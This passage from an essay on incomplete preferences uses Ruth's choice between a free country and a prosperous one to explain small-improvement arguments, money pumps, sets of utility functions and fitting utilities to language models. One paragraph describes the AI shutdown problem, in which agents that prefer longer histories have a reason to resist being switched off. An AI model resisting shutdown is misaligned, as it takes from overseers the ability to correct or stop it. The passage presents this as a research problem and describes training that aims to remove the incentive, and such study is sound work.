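The highest honesty available is 2 and the highest kindness is 3, so A scores 1 + 1/3 and B scores 1/2 + 1, and she chooses B. If we add an option D with no honesty and 12 units of kindness, the highest kindness becomes 12, so A scores about 1.08, B scores 0.75 and D scores 1. She now chooses A, though she rejected it for B before D was added. Her choices violate condition α, and unlike in the case of the last mango, she can't explain the violation by saying that D changed what it means to choose A.

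Any rule for setting the scale commits her to particular trade-offs between honesty and kindness, and she has to ask whether she accepts them. She might judge that she would tell a small lie to spare a friend a week's misery but not an awkward minute, and look for the point in between where she is unsure. These judgements limit how much kindness can count against honesty, and she doesn't need a rule for averaging to make them. If she is also unsure about the judgements and tries to average over that uncertainty, she again has to choose a unit.

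## Choosing between a free country and a prosperous one

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of two options that are good and bad in such different ways that it may make no sense to call either one better. Ruth lives in a democracy where she runs a severe risk of poverty. She could move to a country where she would have a steady job but nobody has any political freedom. After months of thinking, she prefers neither option, but she would be annoyed to be told that she must therefore be indifferent between them.

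If Ruth is right about herself, she has a preferential gap between the two countries, so her preferences are incomplete and no single utility function can represent them. We dealt with the last mango and the coin toss by describing the outcomes more fully, but that doesn't help here because Ruth already knows what both countries are like.

### A thousand dollars more

We can test whether Ruth is indifferent and just dislikes the word by improving one option slightly. Let F be staying in the free country, S moving for a salary of $49,000, and S+ moving for $50,000. Ruth prefers S+ to S. If she were indifferent between S and F, transitivity would require her to prefer S+ to F. But she is as torn between S+ and F as she was between S and F, so she wasn't indifferent.

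Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, contrasts a choice between two pots of ten dollar bills with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to either pot settles the first choice, but adding a dollar to the egg may not settle the second. A large enough improvement can still settle a choice like the second, as Ruth would go to the secure country if it held free elections.

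The test assumes transitivity. Raleigh (2023) objects in *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* that we need an independent reason to trust transitivity more than completeness. If we start from completeness instead, Ruth must be indifferent between F and S and also between F and S+. Her preference for S+ over S then shows that her indifference isn't transitive, as with the drinker who couldn't taste one grain of sugar. Unlike the drinker, Ruth can easily tell the two salaries apart, but a defender of completeness could say that she has only a rough impression of how the countries compare, and that $1,000 is too little to change it.

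Ruth might also have a preference that she hasn't discovered yet. If so, more time or better information should help her find it, so this explanation becomes less plausible the longer she thinks without success. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) describes two other readings, using a choice between careers as a clarinettist and a lawyer. The first is that the person definitely neither prefers one career nor is indifferent between them. The second is that it is indeterminate which of these attitudes she has, just as it may be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. On either reading, a small raise could leave Ruth undecided.

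### Several utility functions at once

We can represent a gap in Ruth's preferences by giving her a set of utility functions instead of one. She prefers one option to another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. Suppose we score each option for freedom and security, and each function is a weighted average of the two scores. Ruth rejects any weight on freedom below 1/4 or above 3/4, but her values don't determine which of the remaining weights to use.

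| | Freedom | Security | Utility with weight 1/4 on freedom | Utility with weight 3/4 on freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F: stay | 10 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| S: move for $49,000 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| S+: move for $50,000 | 2 | 10.4 | 8.3 | 4.1 |

Both functions rank S+ above S, so she prefers S+ to S. But they rank F and S in opposite orders, and they still do so for F and S+, despite the raise. If every further $1,000 adds another 0.4 to security, all her functions would rank moving above staying only if the salary rose above $89,000, and staying above moving only if it fell below about $35,700.

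This differs from being unsure of the right weight and averaging over the possibilities. If Ruth settled on a weight of 1/2, F and S would both be worth 6 and S+ would be worth 6.2, so the raise would be enough to make her prefer S+ to F.

In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a representation theorem for such sets. It drops completeness, keeps von Neumann's other axioms and strengthens continuity. Ruth's beliefs may be imprecise too, since she may be unable to say how likely poverty is. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) uses a theorem of Richard Bradley's that represents such an agent by a set of pairs, each containing a probability function and a desirability function.

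Someone with incomplete preferences can still choose sensibly. Sen distinguished a best option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal option, which is not worse than any other. Between F and S, Ruth has no best option, but both are maximal. If S+ is also available, F and S+ are maximal and S is not. Sen's example was the donkey that starves between two haystacks because it can't rank them. Both haystacks are maximal and starving isn't, so the donkey should eat from one of them, even if it has no reason to choose that one over the other.

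Luttens, van Hees and Jitendranath (2025) similarly conclude that small-improvement arguments need not threaten the possibility of rational choice. They add that the threat arguably arises only if the agent's preferences are complete.

### The broker's offers

If Ruth may choose any maximal option, someone might be able to take advantage of her. Suppose she already has a contract for the $50,000 job, and a broker tells her in advance about two offers. The first lets her cancel the contract and stay at home. If she cancels, the second lets her sign a new contract for the same job at $49,000.

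1. She doesn't prefer the $50,000 job to staying at home, so her preferences allow her to cancel.
2. She doesn't prefer staying at home to the $49,000 job, so they also allow her to sign.
3. She now has the job at $49,000 when she could have kept it at $50,000.

This is a money pump, like the one for the stamp collector with circular preferences. But the collector preferred each swap, while nothing forces Ruth to sign the second contract. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls such a pump non-forcing and admits it would be a poor way to make money. Ruth might cancel and stay home, leaving the broker with a contract he may not want.

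Thornley answers with a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option you turned down earlier. Once Ruth has given up the $50,000 job, she refuses the $49,000 one and stays at home. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she doesn't prefer the $49,000 job to staying.

The policy never makes her act against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows about the offers in advance, and she thinks ahead. Suppose that she gives up A and then has to choose between B and C. The policy rules out B because she prefers A to B, so she would have to take C even though she prefers B to C. But by transitivity she also prefers A to C. Both options are worse than A, so she would have kept A in the first place.

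Gustafsson objects that the policy gives weight to a sunk cost. When Ruth considers the $49,000 contract, the $50,000 one is gone, and he thinks only the options still available should guide her. The parent who refused a second coin toss rejected the same principle. If we accept that principle, Ruth's mistake was cancelling the first contract, because cancelling couldn't get her anything she preferred and might have left her with something worse.

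So perhaps she should be cautious, and avoid any step that might leave her worse off and can't leave her better off. Gustafsson shows that a broker can exploit this caution. Ruth again starts with the $50,000 contract and knows that she will get these offers in order, until she accepts one:

- Change to a contract at $49,000.
- Change to a contract at $48,000.
- Cancel for free and stay at home.
- Cancel for a fee of $1,000 and stay at home.

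If she refuses all four offers, she keeps the $50,000 job. But suppose she reasons backwards from the last offer. She might accept it, because she has no preference between the $50,000 job and paying the fee to stay at home. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her paying to stay at home when she could have done so for free, and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to staying at home. Being cautious, she would accept the third offer if she got that far. The second offer is then a choice between the $48,000 job and staying at home, and she might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave her with the $48,000 job, and couldn't lead to anything she prefers to the $49,000 job. So she accepts the first offer and loses $1,000 a year.

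Thornley's policy also deals with this scheme. Ruth won't accept the $48,000 contract after refusing the $49,000 one, and she won't pay for a cancellation after refusing a free one. She can therefore refuse every offer without risk of ending up worse off.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Gustafsson wants to know what rationality requires, and objects to preferences that would permit Ruth to lose money if she ignored the past. Thornley wants to know whether capable agents with gaps in their preferences will in fact lose money, and an agent that follows his policy won't. Thornley seems right about that. Ruth also gives up less by following the policy than by keeping her promise to the neighbour who had already harvested her corn. Helping him could mean giving up something she wanted, but here the policy only determines her choice when she prefers neither option.

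More broadly, Thornley disputes the common claim in AI safety that "coherence theorems" show that agents who don't maximise expected utility will choose strategies that are worse by their own standards. Von Neumann's and Savage's theorems don't cover such losses. Money-pump arguments do, but they rely on assumptions that one can reject. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

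An earlier paper, *On money pumps*, found that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to money pumps.

### Acting as if she had made up her mind

A better argument for completeness doesn't need the broker. Suppose a coin decides which choice Ruth faces. If it lands heads, she chooses between F and S+. If it lands tails, she chooses between S and F+, which is staying at home with slightly more security (2.4 instead of 2). She has a gap in both cases, so she might choose F on heads and S on tails. This plan has an expected utility of 6 by each of the two functions in the table. The opposite plan, S+ on heads and F+ on tails, has an expected utility of 6.3 by the first function and 6.1 by the second. The opposite plan is better by all of Ruth's functions, although neither of her choices looked wrong on its own.

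To avoid this, she has to compare whole plans. If she can also randomise between plans, any plan that no other plan beats on both freedom and security maximises some weighted sum of the two. So within one large decision that she foresees, she will act as if she had one utility function.

Petersen proposes a rule for choosing among plans. At each point, the agent considers the plans acceptable by its current preferences and may pick any that no other acceptable plan beat at an earlier point. He proves that an agent following the rule never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, and extends the result to many decisions under uncertainty.

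One reader of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that this "just frontloads all the trammelling". Trammelling is Petersen's term for the process by which an agent with gaps in its preferences comes to behave as if they were complete. The reader worried that the agent chooses arbitrarily at the start and behaves that way from then on.

Petersen answers with the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will eat, but it could equally well have set off towards the water, so its route doesn't show that it preferred hay. For agents that don't know which choices are coming, Petersen proves limits on how far the gaps in their preferences can close. The gaps don't close at all if no new options appear.

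The answer is right about the mule's preferences, but the reader is right about how it behaves after it sets off. Ruth's preferences and later behavior differ in the same way. If she turns down S+ to stay at home, then under Thornley's policy she must refuse S from then on. A utility function fitted to her later choices would rank F above S, though she has no such preference and would have chosen differently with another history.

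Even if planning like this has benefits, they may not be worth the effort. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the philosopher Adam Bales argued in 2023 that behaving as an expected utility maximiser can have significant drawbacks and bring only limited benefits. They add that maximising many utility functions is computationally intractable. A defender of completeness could reply that more capable agents can do more planning, and that an agent making many decisions has more to gain from a consistent rate of exchange. That gives Ruth a reason to adopt some weighting, but no reason to choose a particular one.

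Thornley's interest in gaps comes from the problem of designing AI systems that don't resist being shut down. An agent that prefers longer histories to shorter ones has a reason to stop people from switching it off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. In simple simulated grids, the agents performed their tasks almost as well as possible while choosing nearly at random how long to run.

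### Asking people who can't decide

Gaps in a person's preferences are hard to observe in ordinary choices, because someone who has to choose will pick something. In an experiment published in 2019, Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl had participants choose between a bet with unknown odds and each of a series of bets with known odds, or let a random device decide. As the known odds improve, a person with complete preferences should switch from the first bet to the second, and be indifferent at no more than one level of the odds. Many participants used the random device at several levels. This is consistent with a gap in their preferences, but they may also have randomised to hedge against the unknown odds.

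In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti asked people to rank gambles for money and allowed them to leave pairs unranked. They based payments on the preferences they estimated from each person's rankings, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. About 40% of participants occasionally said they couldn't rank a pair. The rate was similar for people with precise and imprecise beliefs about the odds, and when the odds were known. Nielsen and Rigotti concluded that the unranked pairs came more from what people wanted than from what they believed.

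When participants had to choose, they chose less consistently and reversed their preferences more often. Counting such indirect signs, Nielsen and Rigotti found evidence of incomplete preferences in up to 98% of participants. The 40% figure is easier to interpret because the higher figure includes reversals, which carelessness can also cause. Both experiments used modest sums of money, which should be fairly easy to compare, so incomplete preferences may be more common when people compare freedom with security.

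*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports that incompleteness and intransitivity appeared together in its experimental data on choice under uncertainty. Theories that use sets of utility functions allow only incompleteness, while another group of theories allows only intransitivity. This makes Raleigh's objection more serious, because if people's strict preferences sometimes form cycles, we can't safely infer a gap in their preferences when a small improvement fails to settle their choice.

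### What a preference is made of

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that even a set of utility functions leaves out the important reasons behind people's preferences. A preference only ranks one option above another. People usually form preferences from reasons that use concepts such as honesty, beauty and health, which both describe something and evaluate it. Philosophers call these concepts "thick", and call "better" "thin" because it describes so little of the thing it ranks.

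Applying a thick concept can take a lot of reasoning. To judge whether an act was helpful, we have to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act made it easier. We can't always reduce such a concept to a feature listed next to an option's price or weight.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a three-stage model of human decisions. In the first stage, evaluation, a person judges the options separately by each concept that matters to her. Ruth might rank the countries by political freedom, by security and by how often she could see her family. In the second, commensuration, she weighs these judgements against one another as far as she can in that context, leaving some options unranked if necessary. In the third, she decides using whatever ranking she has.

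The second stage may produce a complete ranking in one context but not in another. When Ruth compares two jobs in the same town, she may readily trade salary against holidays, and a utility function will describe her well. But she may be unwilling or unable to trade freedom against salary.

The model can also help with unfamiliar options. Suppose a third country has a free press but no elections. We can infer little about how Ruth would rank it from her past choices between countries, but we can make a reasonable guess if we know what she means by political freedom and why she cares about it. Dietrich and List predicted Polite Pauline's choices in a similar way, but they treated each property as something an option either has or lacks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want to explain how a person decides whether a concept applies.

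"Cooperation" is a thick concept too. A utility function can give "built together" a value of 1, but this assumes Ruth has already decided whether a boat counts as built together when her neighbour secretly hired someone to do his share.

One weakness of the model is that it fits every pattern of choice, including that of the guest who counted fruit, if the weighing can change freely with context. It therefore needs outside evidence about what Ruth's concepts mean to her and when she is willing to trade them off. Her choices may not provide enough, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest also using what language models have learned about evaluative words from human writing.

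### A useful approximation

Utility functions remain useful even if nobody's preferences fit one exactly. A list of all Ruth's preferences, pair by pair, would be enormous and would give no information about options missing from it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that utility functions are useful partly because they are compact, and say that any alternative should be compact too.

The LessWrong post *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* presents decision field theory as a better model of how people choose. In this model, a person's attention moves between the possible results of each action, and support for the actions builds up until one of them reaches a threshold. If Ruth thinks first about poverty and then about censorship, she may lean toward the prosperous country and then toward the free one. The model predicts that people under time pressure will more often stick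 with the status quo, which standard utility theory doesn't explain.

A commenter on the post replied that economists predict a lot with much simpler assumptions. For example, people buy less of something when its price rises and nothing else changes, and price ceilings cause shortages. The post's author agreed that utility functions are sometimes a useful simplification. A simple model can thus predict how buyers as a group respond to prices even if not every buyer has complete preferences.

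Suppose we approximate Ruth's preferences with one function from her set, which gives freedom a weight of 1/2. Whenever she prefers one option to another, every function in the set agrees, so this one never contradicts her preferences. But it adds preferences she doesn't have. This may do little harm if an economist is predicting how many people will emigrate, but an adviser who used the function to make Ruth's decision would send her abroad for an extra $1,000, even though she hasn't settled the question herself.

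In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues fitted utility functions to language models. They asked models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes described in words, then estimated a utility for each outcome, allowing for some randomness in the answers. The functions fitted larger models better, and larger models' preferences contained fewer cycles. But the models had to choose one of the two outcomes, so the method couldn't distinguish a gap in a model's preferences from indifference or a weak preference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a similar problem with the human choices used to train AI systems, because people usually can't answer that two options are incomparable. The fitted utilities may also depend on how the questions are asked. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba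 Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that the preferences models express in surveys and similar tests can change considerably with the format of the question, so a function fitted to answers in one format may fail to predict the same model's answers in another.
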